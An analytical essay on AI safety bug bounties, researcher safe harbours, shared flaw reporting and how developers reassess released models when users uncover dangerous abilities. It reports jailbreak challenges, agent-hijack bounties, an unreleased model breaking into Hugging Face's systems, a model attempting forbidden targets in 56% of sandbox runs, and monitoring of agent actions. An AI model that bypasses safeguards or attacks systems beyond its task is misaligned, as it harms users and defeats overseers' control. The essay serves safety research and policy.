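Anthropic uses bounties to test its safeguards. In August 2024, it offered money for a universal jailbreak, a method that consistently gets past a model's safeguards across many topics (*Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*). Invited participants had to make the model answer a set number of harmful questions. A week-long challenge followed in February 2025, with eight levels of questions related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One of the four winning teams passed every level with a universal jailbreak, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Anthropic ran another invitation-only round that May (Anthropic,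 2025).

OpenAI's bio bounties are similar. The *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) set ten questions, and the *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) set five. To win the top prize in either program, a participant had to find one prompt that got answers to all its questions in a new chat without triggering OpenAI's moderation. By July 2026 the maximum reward had doubled, according to Pakistan Today's *Pakistani AI Researchers* (2026).

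In March, OpenAI (2026) launched a public Safety Bug Bounty that excludes jailbreaks. It pays mainly for ways to hijack an AI agent, extract the company's proprietary information or evade account restrictions. Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* reports the program's top reward, and an undated post, *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, counts its payouts.

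Google (2023) excluded jailbreaks when it first extended its bounties to AI. Its dedicated AI programme of October 2025 also excludes them, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Google considers a bounty the wrong way to deal with objectionable content and asks people to report it through its products.

| Programme | What earns a reward | Top reward | Participation or results |
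|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, August 2024 | Universal jailbreak | $15,000 | 183 people, over 3,000 hours |
| Anthropic, February 2025 | Passing all eight levels | $20,000 | 339 people, $55,000 paid to four teams |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Universal jailbreak | $25,000 | – |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Universal jailbreak | $35,000 | – |
| OpenAI bio bounties, 2025 and 2026 | Universal jailbreak | $25,000, later $50,000 | – |
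| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty, 2026 | Hijacked agents, leaks, evasion of account restrictions | $7,500 | Six rewards, recently averaging $250 |
| Google AI programme, 2025 | Attacks on users' accounts and data, theft of models | $20,000 | Over $430,000 paid for AI flaws before it began |

Anthropic's programmes and OpenAI's bio bounties pay for safeguard bypasses, while Google's programme and OpenAI's public programme mostly pay for security problems. None of them lists a newly found ability as grounds for a reward.

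Some rules leave a little room to reward users who discover an ability. OpenAI will consider reports that its rules don't otherwise cover, case by case, if they show a direct path to user harm and a specific remedy. Google refuses to pay for harmful uses that are "already possible with other tools", so a new harmful use might qualify. Slatton's chess games and Price's proof would have earned nothing, since neither harmed anyone. A report that o3 could work out where a stranger's photo was taken might have met OpenAI's test of harm, but it would have been hard to suggest a specific remedy because the skill is so closely tied to understanding pictures.

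A jailbreak bounty is also unlikely to uncover an ability that the company has not thought of, because the company writes the questions that entrants try to make the model answer. The winner shows that the safeguards can be bypassed, but a company that has tested a version without them already knows that the model can answer the questions.

Requiring repeatability can exclude rare results. OpenAI pays for an attack that hijacks someone's agent only if it works at least half the time. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* objects that one success may be all a terrorist group needs. A threshold makes sense for deciding which attacks to fix first, but it would be a poor rule for abilities whose results anyone can check, because a correct proof, for example, is still correct if the model finds it only once in a thousand attempts.

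The sums are small for the work involved. If one participant had won the full $15,000 in Anthropic's first round, the group would have earned less than $5 an hour on average. OpenAI pays far more for conventional security flaws. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the company raised its maximum reward for these flaws to $172,000 in November 2026. That is about 23 times the top reward in its Safety Bug Bounty.

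### Prizes, hackathons and free access

ARC Prize rewards outsiders for getting better results from available models. Its hidden puzzles and automatic scoring make it easy to tell who has improved on earlier entries. But the organisers have to choose the task in advance, so this kind of contest would not reward someone for discovering an ability nobody had thought to test.

A hackathon, a short event where people build whatever they like, is better suited to open-ended discovery. *Hackathons and Model Capabilities*, an insider's recollections of early GPT models and the image generator DALL·E, describes colleagues putting new models into a Slack channel and inviting imaginative people to play with them. People sometimes first discovered some of a model's abilities at hackathons. One participant got a GPT-3 model to write diagrams in the Mermaid language, and another experiment got a model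 that output only text to produce a file for 3D printing a plain block.

These events also showed that the set-up mattered a great deal. A model played tic-tac-toe reliably only after people tried different ways of drawing the board and settled on dashes and vertical bars, with no empty spaces. Such sessions are cheap, and a company can hold them before release. Their main weakness is that colleagues tend to have more similar interests and assumptions than a large group of strangers.

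Free access helps people who could not otherwise afford to explore. The Center for AI Safety's *Compute Cluster* gives safety researchers free use of 80 graphics processors, and some companies give researchers credits for their models. Smaller gifts can also help. An AI researcher gave Price and Barreto two ChatGPT Pro subscriptions, which let them continue their work on Erdős problems. Recipients of credits and subscriptions can try unlikely ideas because the support doesn't depend on success, but it gives them no particular reason to report a discovery to the developer.

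### Why discoverers keep quiet

A start-up that gets an ordinary model to do a valuable job can sell the result as long as its competitors don't know the method. It could lose that advantage by telling the developer, which might build the method into its own product.

Researchers risk losing their accounts, because companies' terms of service forbid much of the testing they need to do. Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who had investigated whether its image generator plagiarised existing work. Lost subscription fees in such cases quickly reach hundreds of dollars, and bans on credit cards and email addresses make it hard to open a new account.

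*A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) describes an implicit threat to ban people who demonstrate safety flaws. This evidence comes from people campaigning for a policy change, and part of it rests on informal conversations among colleagues, so it could overstate the problem. But those conversations left out anyone the rules had deterred from starting such research, so they could also understate it.

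Outside discoverers also face legal uncertainty. Under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a company can sue someone who uses a computer without authorisation or goes beyond the access it has authorised. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows lawsuits against people who get around technical protections on copyrighted material. It is unclear how far either law applies to someone who types an unusual prompt. OpenAI has already alleged that one outside investigation of its models, by the New York Times, amounted to hacking. It made the allegation when seeking to dismiss the newspaper's copyright lawsuit.

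Official programmes can also restrict what participants disclose. The GPT-5.5 bio bounty placed all prompts, answers, findings and communications under a nondisclosure agreement. This prevents participants from publishing working jailbreaks, but also from telling other developers about a method that may work on their models.

Some findings are dangerous to describe, and Longpre and colleagues report that researchers without guidance may share them only with a few close contacts or choose to study milder problems. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that many researchers didn't know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting channels. Only three of the 12 reporting systems it surveyed accepted anonymous reports.

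### A safe harbour and a shared report

The 2024 proposal for a safe harbour asks companies to make a legal promise and a technical one. Under the legal promise, a company would not sue people who research its models in good faith. It would treat their work as authorised, waive conflicting terms of service, and make known that they acted in good faith if someone else took them to court. Under the technical promise, the company would make every reasonable effort not to penalise their accounts. It would also offer independent review of access applications, a transparent appeals process, and reinstatement of accounts penalised by mistake.

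In return, researchers would have to test only the systems covered by the policy, avoid harming users or accessing other people's data, and report problems promptly. They would also have to keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. A company could not be the sole judge of whether a researcher had acted in good faith, although Meta's and Anthropic's policies allowed this at the time.

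Attackers might claim to be researchers, much as the spies who used Claude Code in 2025 posed as employees of legitimate security firms. Longpre and colleagues reply that legal protection would depend on a person's conduct, which a court can examine afterwards, so the claim would not help someone who broke the rules. That is a good answer about lawsuits, but a company has to decide whether to suspend an account while someone is still using it.

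To deal with this, the proposal would let universities and nonprofit organisations vouch for researchers and take responsibility for any misuse. Each researcher's access would be traceable to the organisation. This should stop most impostors, but it would do little for someone like Price, who had no institution behind him and could appeal only after losing his account. A company also cannot protect anyone from criminal prosecution, so that protection would have to come from governments.

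In 2025, Longpre led a second proposal, for a shared system of flaw reports. The same jailbreak often works on several companies' models, but someone who reports it to one company can't be sure the others will hear of it. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends coordination centres that forward reports by subject. For example, Meta could subscribe to all reports tagged with one of its Llama models, and a government agency could subscribe to all reports about cybersecurity.

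FLARE-AI, a 2026 system that collects reports of flaws through a form and forwards them, puts much of this into practice. The form first asks whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the form refers the person to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime.

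Other reporters then see up to 30 fields in FLARE-AI's form, six of them compulsory. Developers told the form's designers that they need the exact version of the model, the reporter's location, and whether the person used a website, an API or another company's product. Most existing forms collect only the model's name. The reporter can download the finished report or send it to any of dozens of developers, security agencies and incident databases, and FLARE-AI does not keep a copy.

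Longpre and colleagues define a flaw as conditions or behaviour that allow someone to violate a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. An unexpected ability to break into networks would probably meet this definition, but unexpected skill at chess would not. A form for reporting abilities would also need fields for the details that triage depends on, such as the number of attempts.

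### What companies and governments have adopted

After seeing a draft of the 2024 proposal, OpenAI extended its safe harbour, which had covered security research, to include research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety. Longpre and colleagues thought the safe harbour's scope was still somewhat ambiguous.

HackerOne (2026), which runs bounties for many companies, published a standard safe harbour for AI research in January. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith testing as authorised, take no legal action over it, grant limited exemptions from its terms of service, and support researchers against third-party claims. The promise covers only systems the company owns or controls. HackerOne's announcement named no companies that had adopted it. In May, the platform's record for an old disclosure programme run by Anthropic (2026) listed HackerOne's earlier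 safe harbour for software, but the entry for the AI version was blank. Anthropic was closing that programme and moving reports to its main bounty, so the blank entry is weak evidence that it had declined to adopt the AI version.

Governments have done less for outside testers. The US Department of Justice announced in 2022 that it would no longer charge good-faith security researchers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, according to CyberScoop. The policy's definition of such research refers to testing for security flaws, so it may not cover someone who tests whether a model will help make a poison. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report certain incidents, but this requirement does not itself protect outsiders who test their models.

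Shared reporting has made some progress. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the security organisations CERT and MITRE helped develop FLARE-AI, and several of the organisations involved have committed to receiving its reports. Its designers had not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs. In September 2026, OpenAI was working with other companies on a common scale for rating jailbreaks.

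### Designing a reward for ability reports

Anyone offering a bounty for abilities would have to establish that a reported ability was new. Google pays nothing for issues it already knows about, and an outsider can't easily check whether it knew. Publishing a cryptographic hash of each known finding would help. A hash is a short code calculated from a document. Changing one word of the document produces a different code, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct a long document from its hash. Anthropic published hashes of the details of many unrepaired flaws that Mythos Preview had found, so it can later prove what it knew at the time.

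A company could publish a hash of its list of known abilities before opening a bounty. If it then rejected a report as already known, an independent reviewer could inspect the list and check it against the hash. Each entry should give a test, a set-up and a score, so that the company can't fill the list with vague entries such as "good at chemistry". A report would count as new if it beat the listed score by an agreed margin.

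Some claimants would submit the best of a thousand attempts as if it were typical. The company could require them to state a success rate and then repeat the test. If a method works 20% of the time, 20 independent attempts have about a 99% chance of including a success, but at a claimed rate of 1%, it takes about 440 attempts to reach the same chance. Where anyone can check the result, as with a proof, one success should be enough. The bounty should also require claimants to use the released model, because they could train an ability into an open-weight model and then pretend to discover it.

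Payments could rise with how dangerous the ability is and how easy it is to reproduce. A harmless surprise might earn a few hundred dollars, while an easily reproduced method that brought a model close to a capability threshold might earn as much as a major security flaw. This would tempt people to split one discovery into several reports, or to hold it back while they made it more dangerous. Paying mainly for the first report, with smaller payments for later improvements, would weaken both incentives.

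The company would have its own reason to understate an ability's severity, because confirming a severe ability might oblige it to pay for stronger safeguards or withdraw a product. An independent panel could therefore decide the rating. An event for finding flaws in AI at the 2024 DEF CON security conference used a similar arrangement, in which participants prepared statistically valid reports and an independent panel settled disputes.

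A large reward would also attract poor reports. Open-source maintainers already receive a large number written by AI, so the company would need automatic checks before people read anything. For the most dangerous subjects, it would also have to vet participants, as the bio bounties do, to avoid paying strangers to learn how to do harm. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* suggests that people without credentials could qualify by showing their skill in a restricted test environment, with a language model grading their attempts.

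Private disclosure should come with a publication date, so that a company can't suppress the report. Security researchers usually publish a software flaw 90 days after its discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if that comes sooner. An ability may have no patch, however. The developer of a closed model can add a safeguard, but for an open-weight model the waiting period can do little more than give potential victims time to prepare. The panel might then publish the existence of the ability and withhold the method, though even this could encourage attackers by confirming that the ability exists.

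## How a discovery after release changes a risk assessment

When a developer confirms that users have found a dangerous ability in one of its models, it has to reconsider its judgement that the model was safe enough to release. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published rules for making that judgement. The rules mostly concern models that a company is about to train or release, and are less clear about a model that has been available for months and has not changed.

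### From fixed multiples to regular reports

Anthropic's first policy, of September 2023, required new tests after a fourfold rise in effective compute or after three months. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better training methods, so a model trained with three times the computing power and methods three times as efficient has nine times the effective compute. The three-month limit accounted for improvements made after training. Testers also had to raise the alarm while a model was still a factor of six short of a dangerous level. OpenAI's first framework, of December 2023, called for tests at every doubling of effective compute. Google DeepMind's first framework, of May 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold rise and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

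Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records how the company changed these numbers. In October 2024 it extended the three months to six, because frequent deadlines had left teams too little time to improve their methods. It also dropped the sixfold buffer, explaining that the science of testing was not mature enough to predict the right buffer with confidence. Testers now had to match the effort they expected from attackers and estimate informally how later research would affect the results.

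Anthropic had also had trouble following the old rule. Its policy page (Anthropic, 2026) lists the shortcomings the company found that October. It had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer, and some tests left out basic methods such as step-by-step prompting, which AI Dungeon players had used four years earlier. Davidson and colleagues had estimated that this kind of prompting improved results on many tests as much as a more than ninefold increase in training compute would, which by itself would exceed a sixfold buffer. Anthropic thought it unlikely that the tests had missed much, and the estimate did come from older models that gained more from the method than newer ones.

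Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Version 3.4, which took effect in July, requires it to publish a Risk Report every three to six months covering every model it offers to the public. This schedule suits undiscovered abilities better than a rule triggered by increases in training compute, because Anthropic has to reassess models that have not changed. But each report can leave out information from up to the last 30 days before publication, so an ability that users discover just after the cutoff could wait about seven months for the next report.

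Anthropic promises an earlier analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has publicly analysed. It also promises one within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks. Neither promise covers an unexpected ability found in a model that is already on sale, although Anthropic could choose to act sooner.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) makes testing depend mainly on the company's own releases. OpenAI tests a new or updated deployment if it might plausibly reach a capability threshold whose risks the company has not already addressed. Examples include a new frontier model, the release of a model's weights, and a small update that turns out to be unexpectedly capable. For advances made by outsiders, such as a better scaffold, OpenAI promises only to watch for them and reassess its tests "as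 needed".

OpenAI acknowledges that a second assessment may be necessary because it regards a one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling, on capabilities that may emerge". It takes this view even though its testers use the best scaffolds available, a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, and fine-tuning if the weights will become public. If a model solves 30% of a set of dangerous tasks in a test, the company should conclude that it can solve at least 30%. A decision about safety requires an upper limit, and OpenAI gives no formula for deriving one from the lower bound.

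An underestimate of one model's abilities can also carry over to other models. If a model is below OpenAI's High threshold, OpenAI says that models it fine-tunes from that model, or trains to imitate it, ordinarily need no additional safety measures unless there is reason to suspect a significant jump in ability. If users later show that the original model was more capable than OpenAI had thought, the company should recheck those other models too.

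*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of this version, objects that the framework is not much of a commitment and that OpenAI had not worked out how to respond to models at the Critical level. In August 2026, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that the company was rewriting the framework again. That September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out early guidelines for the safety evidence the company wants before continuing a large training run. OpenAI was still working on a framework to make these guidelines official.

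Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels and uses early-warning tests to detect when a model is nearing one. In an update to its framework, Google DeepMind (2025) says it puts safety measures in place before a model reaches a level. In April 2026 it added another set of thresholds, called tracked capability levels, in certain domains. Acting early adds a safety margin, because safeguards already running when an outsider improves the model will also apply to the improved version.

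### What a safety margin has to cover

Suppose that a model would become dangerous if its effective compute were six times as high. Its margin, M, is then 6. Three things can use up the margin before the next test. Further training multiplies effective compute by t. Better elicitation has the same effect as multiplying it by e, the compute-equivalent gain. The testers may also have underestimated the model from the start, by a factor s. The model stays below the threshold as long as

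t × e × s < M.

A company that retests after every fourfold rise allows t to reach almost 4. That leaves a factor of 6/4 = 1.5 for elicitation and error together. If someone publishes a method worth a factor of 5, the product rises to 20, and the model is well past the threshold.

For a released model that nobody has retrained, t is 1, and the same method uses up most of the margin without crossing the threshold (5 is less than 6). But the model now performs as if its effective compute had risen fivefold, which is more than the rise that should prompt a new test. The company's records show no rise, because the outsider did no training. Only a time limit, or a rule triggered directly by new methods, would prompt the company to reassess the model.

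To use a margin, testers have to convert it into points on a test. If the score rises by g points with every tenfold increase in effective compute, a margin of M equals g × log₁₀ M points. Suppose g is 20 and a model becomes dangerous at a score of 70%. In the last column of the table, the company's effective compute is assumed to grow tenfold each year.

| Margin | Points below the dangerous score | Score at which to act | How much earlier the safeguards must be ready |
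|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 16 | 54% | 9 months |
| 30 | 30 | 40% | 18 months |
| 100 | 40 | 30% | 2 years |

A larger margin therefore slows the company down, because it has to build safeguards or hold back a product well before any available test shows that the model is dangerous. If no better elicitation method appears, the delay will have been unnecessary.

The size of the margin is a forecast because e has to cover methods that nobody has yet invented. Past methods are only a rough guide. The gains that Davidson and colleagues estimated varied so widely that they could reasonably support a margin of 10 or of 100. The figures also come mostly from mathematics, programming and general knowledge, so they are weak evidence about the help that better elicitation would give someone making a weapon.

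The conversion into points also assumes that scores rise smoothly. A margin of 16 points gives little protection if a score jumps by 40. In 2024, Anthropic thought the lack of a firm buffer posed little risk for the time being, partly because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but it added that precise predictions might become necessary later.

Companies sometimes use forecasts more directly. Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress, which counts as met if the company observes or expects such a doubling. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met this threshold, judging by the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself,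 "though this assessment is uncertain". Such a rule lets a company act on an expected ability before any model shows it. A similar rule for elicitation would let a company act on the methods it expects outsiders to find.

### Whether testers can stand in for everyone else

Tests before release can put an upper limit on a risk if the testers are at least as good at getting dangerous work out of the model as anyone who will use it later. Safety researchers call such a team a bounding adversary. If it fails, weaker users should fail too. But the testers' failure doesn't set an upper limit on the risk if later users are more skilled than they were.

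The condition plausibly holds against an individual attacker when the model runs on the company's own computers. The company can hire specialists, pay for ample computing, and give those specialists a version of the model that does not refuse requests. The attacker has to get past the safeguards repeatedly without losing the account.

Attackers may have more time than the people who tested the model before release. Thirty testers working 40 hours a week for four weeks put in 4,800 hours, while five attackers working full-time for a year put in about 10,000. The attackers can also copy any method published in the meantime, whereas the testers could use only what existed when they finished. The testers' advantage therefore shrinks after release, even if no attacker is as skilled.

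Sometimes testers have no advantage over users. With Greenblatt's scaffold, GPT-4o solved more than eight times as many of the hidden ARC puzzles as it had with ARC Prize's plain prompt, so treating the plain-prompt score as an upper limit would have greatly underestimated what the model could do.

A company can deal with testers' shrinking advantage over users by forecasting later gains and leaving a margin, or by repeating the tests with the latest methods. If it retests every six months, each round of testers only has to stay ahead of users for the next six months. This works as long as the company can change or withdraw the model when a new round produces a worrying result.

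With an open-weight model, the testers would have to anticipate what anyone who later studies it could find, including professional researchers with years to spend and equipment the company lacks. No company can hire a team stronger than the rest of the field. OpenAI's rule of fine-tuning a model before releasing its weights makes the test more realistic, but it covers only the fine-tuning methods known at the time. Retesting after release can still produce a useful warning, but the company cannot recall the weights.

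Companies seldom measure whether their testers have an advantage over outside users, but Anthropic tried to do so for safeguard bypasses. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company set a goal in February 2026 of building an internal method that could find ways past its filters for chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined. It built an automated system, compared it with bounties that ran from 20 April to 11 September, and marked the goal as complete in October.

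Anthropic set the goal of matching hundreds of bounty participants because it expected attackers more sophisticated than its existing methods could simulate. That standard is demanding, but a state-sponsored group may still be stronger. The comparison also concerns forbidden answers that Anthropic already knew to look for, so an internal team could find more bypasses than the public and still never ask the question that reveals an unknown ability.

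### When a judgement depends on what a model can't do

A developer can argue that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous ability, because its training has made it unlikely to use the ability harmfully, or because safeguards would prevent the harm. A dangerous ability discovered after release directly undermines only the first argument, so its effect on the risk assessment depends on how much the case for safety relies on that argument.

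The August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses whether the company's models might cause a catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing goals their developer did not intend. It first claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, such as the skill to do serious harm unnoticed. Later claims concern the models' tendencies and the measures that would limit any damage. Anthropic lists as a limitation the possibility that the models' covert capabilities are stronger than it believes.

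In its policy, Anthropic expects this kind of argument to depend less on limited ability over time. While serious sabotage by models is merely plausible, a developer's case for safety may be simple and rest heavily on what the models can't do. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, Anthropic expects the case to draw on some combination of monitoring, restrictions on the models, and evidence that they have no tendency to deceive or sabotage people. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and took more subjective judgements than it would like.

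An invented example shows how much can depend on limited ability. Suppose a company puts the chance that a model could secretly cause a disaster at 2%, the chance that its training left it with a tendency to do so at 10%, and the chance that the safeguards would fail at 30%. If these are independent, the combined risk is

0.02 × 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.0006,

or 0.06%. If a user then shows that the model is far more skilled than the company thought, and the first figure rises to 50%, the combined risk becomes 1.5%. It has grown 25-fold although the model and its safeguards are the same as before.

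A company that assumed from the start that the model had the skill, and relied only on the model's training and safeguards, would have no estimate of ability to revise when users discovered the skill. But it would need much stronger evidence about the training and safeguards, so companies may be tempted to rely on low measured ability while they can still demonstrate it.

### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

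OpenAI had to assess Astra, the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra, on incomplete evidence. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, dated 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical threshold for hacking. It had come to this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of internal tests and expert opinion.

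OpenAI acted without waiting for a firmer result. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring for risky actions whenever Astra was used as an agent. It also arranged for government agencies and safety organisations to test the model.

Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI was to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the partial pause that followed as the first time OpenAI had paused aspects of AI development over safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, says the company suspended one kind of training, reinforcement learning, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.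 The company continued smaller-scale training, while its largest planned run remained on hold.

Astra was only one reason for the pause. During a security test, another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The pause therefore does not clearly show how OpenAI responds when it suspects that a model has crossed a threshold.

The new monitoring system applied the same principle on a small scale. When it raised an alarm about a critical security boundary, staff had 30 minutes to prove the alarm false. If they could not, they were expected to stop the activity. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered.

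By 1 September, OpenAI had enough evidence to rate Astra Critical. The model had a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known software flaws, but it might have seen some of those flaws in training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, which runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. On this test, Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In a separate assessment by experts, it took over a computer through a well-protected browser, which only had to open a single file.

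OpenAI also tested whether Astra would attack the systems around it when a task was too hard. In a simulated environment without the usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach forbidden targets in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI concluded that its safeguards were good enough for release and put Astra on sale two days later.

Whether it makes sense to act on such uncertainty depends on the costs. Let p be the chance that the model has crossed the threshold, K the cost of precautions, and H the harm they would prevent if it has. Precautions are worth taking when p × H > K, which is the same as

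p > K/H.

If the harm would be 100 times as great as the burden of the precautions, the company should act once the probability of harm exceeds 1%. A company that waits for proof won't act until that probability is close to 100%. But developers may rarely be able to rule out harm, and those following this rule would then have to treat every model as dangerous. OpenAI avoided this by taking temporary precautions while it investigated.

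A company could follow the same sequence after a discovery by users, but it would be under more pressure. OpenAI took 25 days to go from "cannot rule out" to a rating, and no customer had access to Astra during that time. If Astra had already been on sale, attackers could have used it throughout, so the temporary restrictions would have mattered more than the eventual rating.

OpenAI set Astra's rating before release, from evidence it had largely gathered itself, so the rating is not an example of an outside discovery raising a released model's rating. GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale with a High rating when the British government tested it on Zero Energy, but the model's failures on that test gave OpenAI no reason to raise the rating.

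### What the law requires when nobody has been hurt

To comply with the EU's code of practice, OpenAI reassesses a model's risks and updates its report on the model when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its reasons for accepting those risks. OpenAI's examples are further training, new uses of the model, and a serious incident. It does not list discoveries by users, but a convincing demonstration of a dangerous ability that the company thought the model lacked would meet the general test, even if the ability had harmed nobody.

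OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It makes an exception if a model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the code. The first exception works poorly for latent capabilities, because users can discover one without the model having changed. A company that took the wording literally could skip an update even though the old report was wrong. The general duty should prevent this, as long as someone at the company recognizes that the discovery affects the report.

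When OpenAI accepts a model's risks, it also records the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons might no longer hold. It could use this record to decide in advance which discoveries would require a new assessment. For instance, it could commit to reassessing the model if any published scaffold brought the model's score within ten points of the level at which OpenAI would act. This would leave less to OpenAI's discretion than reassessing "as needed".

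California's frontier AI law, SB 53, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. Most of the incidents it defines involve deaths, injuries or other harm that has already happened. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Even this exception covers only what a model has done, so a user's demonstration of what a model could do would not normally qualify.

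SB 53 may still matter indirectly, because it requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. OpenAI's governance framework serves this purpose. If a company promises in its framework to retest released models, the state can penalise it for breaking that promise. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also focuses on incidents and allows 72 hours to report them. Under either law, a company that confirmed a dangerous ability in a released model would probably have no incident to report until something went wrong.

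### What a developer can still change

A company that runs its own model can respond within hours. OpenAI already has Astra refuse a wider range of hacking requests from accounts it considers risky, and it could extend that limit to all users while it investigates. It can also restrict an ability to approved users, add a filter, or retrain the model to refuse. Its safety advisers try to recommend the most targeted and least disruptive measures possible, so withdrawing the whole model would normally be a last resort.

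| Response | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Limit access to the ability | The company restricts accounts or functions | Impossible for copies people already have |
| Add safeguards | Filters, monitoring and retraining apply to all users | Users can keep the old version or remove the safeguards |
| Withdraw the model | The company switches it off | The company can stop offering downloads, but copies remain |
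| Warn people and repair their systems | Useful while the company works on safeguards | Often the main remedy |

Each of these has drawbacks, even for a hosted model. OpenAI warned that Astra's checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work by people defending networks. Suppose 100 of every million requests are dangerous, and a filter blocks 95% of those but also wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests. For every million requests, it would stop 95 dangerous ones, let five through, and block about 10,000 harmless ones.

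Anthropic's rules on required responses to a discovery have become less strict. Its 2025 *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model only if the model was far enough from a threshold or had the required stronger safeguards. If Anthropic found that a model needed those safeguards but could not provide them at once, it had to reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime. The 2026 policy separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic will not commit to the full recommendations alone because it fears that if careful companies paused, the least careful would set the pace of AI development.

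If users discover a dangerous ability in a released model, withdrawing that model may achieve little if other companies' models share the ability. If no other model has it, withdrawal would remove the danger, at least until a rival caught up. Anthropic partly accounts for this difference by saying it will delay development and release as needed if it has a clear lead with a model that meets its threshold for automating AI research. It has made no such promise for other abilities, though it says it may pause in any circumstances.

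Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November 2026 so that its safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The pause keeps any unknown abilities in those models away from the public for a while, but it doesn't address abilities that users have yet to find in the models Anthropic has already released.

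A discovery about one company's open-weight model can also change the assessment of another company's hosted model. OpenAI considers the risk that other developers' models already pose when it judges its own safeguards. If a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection, OpenAI may relax its safeguards, but only if this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. A user who finds a dangerous ability in an open-weight model could therefore prompt a review at another company.

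Because developers have few remedies for an open-weight model after release, they need a larger margin before releasing one. Suppose better elicitation doubles a model's equivalent training compute every year. A company that retests its hosted model every six months needs a factor of about 1.4 (2^0.5) to cover the gains between tests. If people use an open-weight model for five years, its developer needs a factor of 32 (2⁵). The doubling rate is an assumption, and the open-weight factor is much more sensitive to it. If the true rate were threefold a year, the hosted model would need a factor of about 1.7 (3^0.5) and the open-weight model would need 243 (3⁵). The company could adjust the hosted model's margin at the next test, but the open-weight developer would learn of the error only after releasing the weights.
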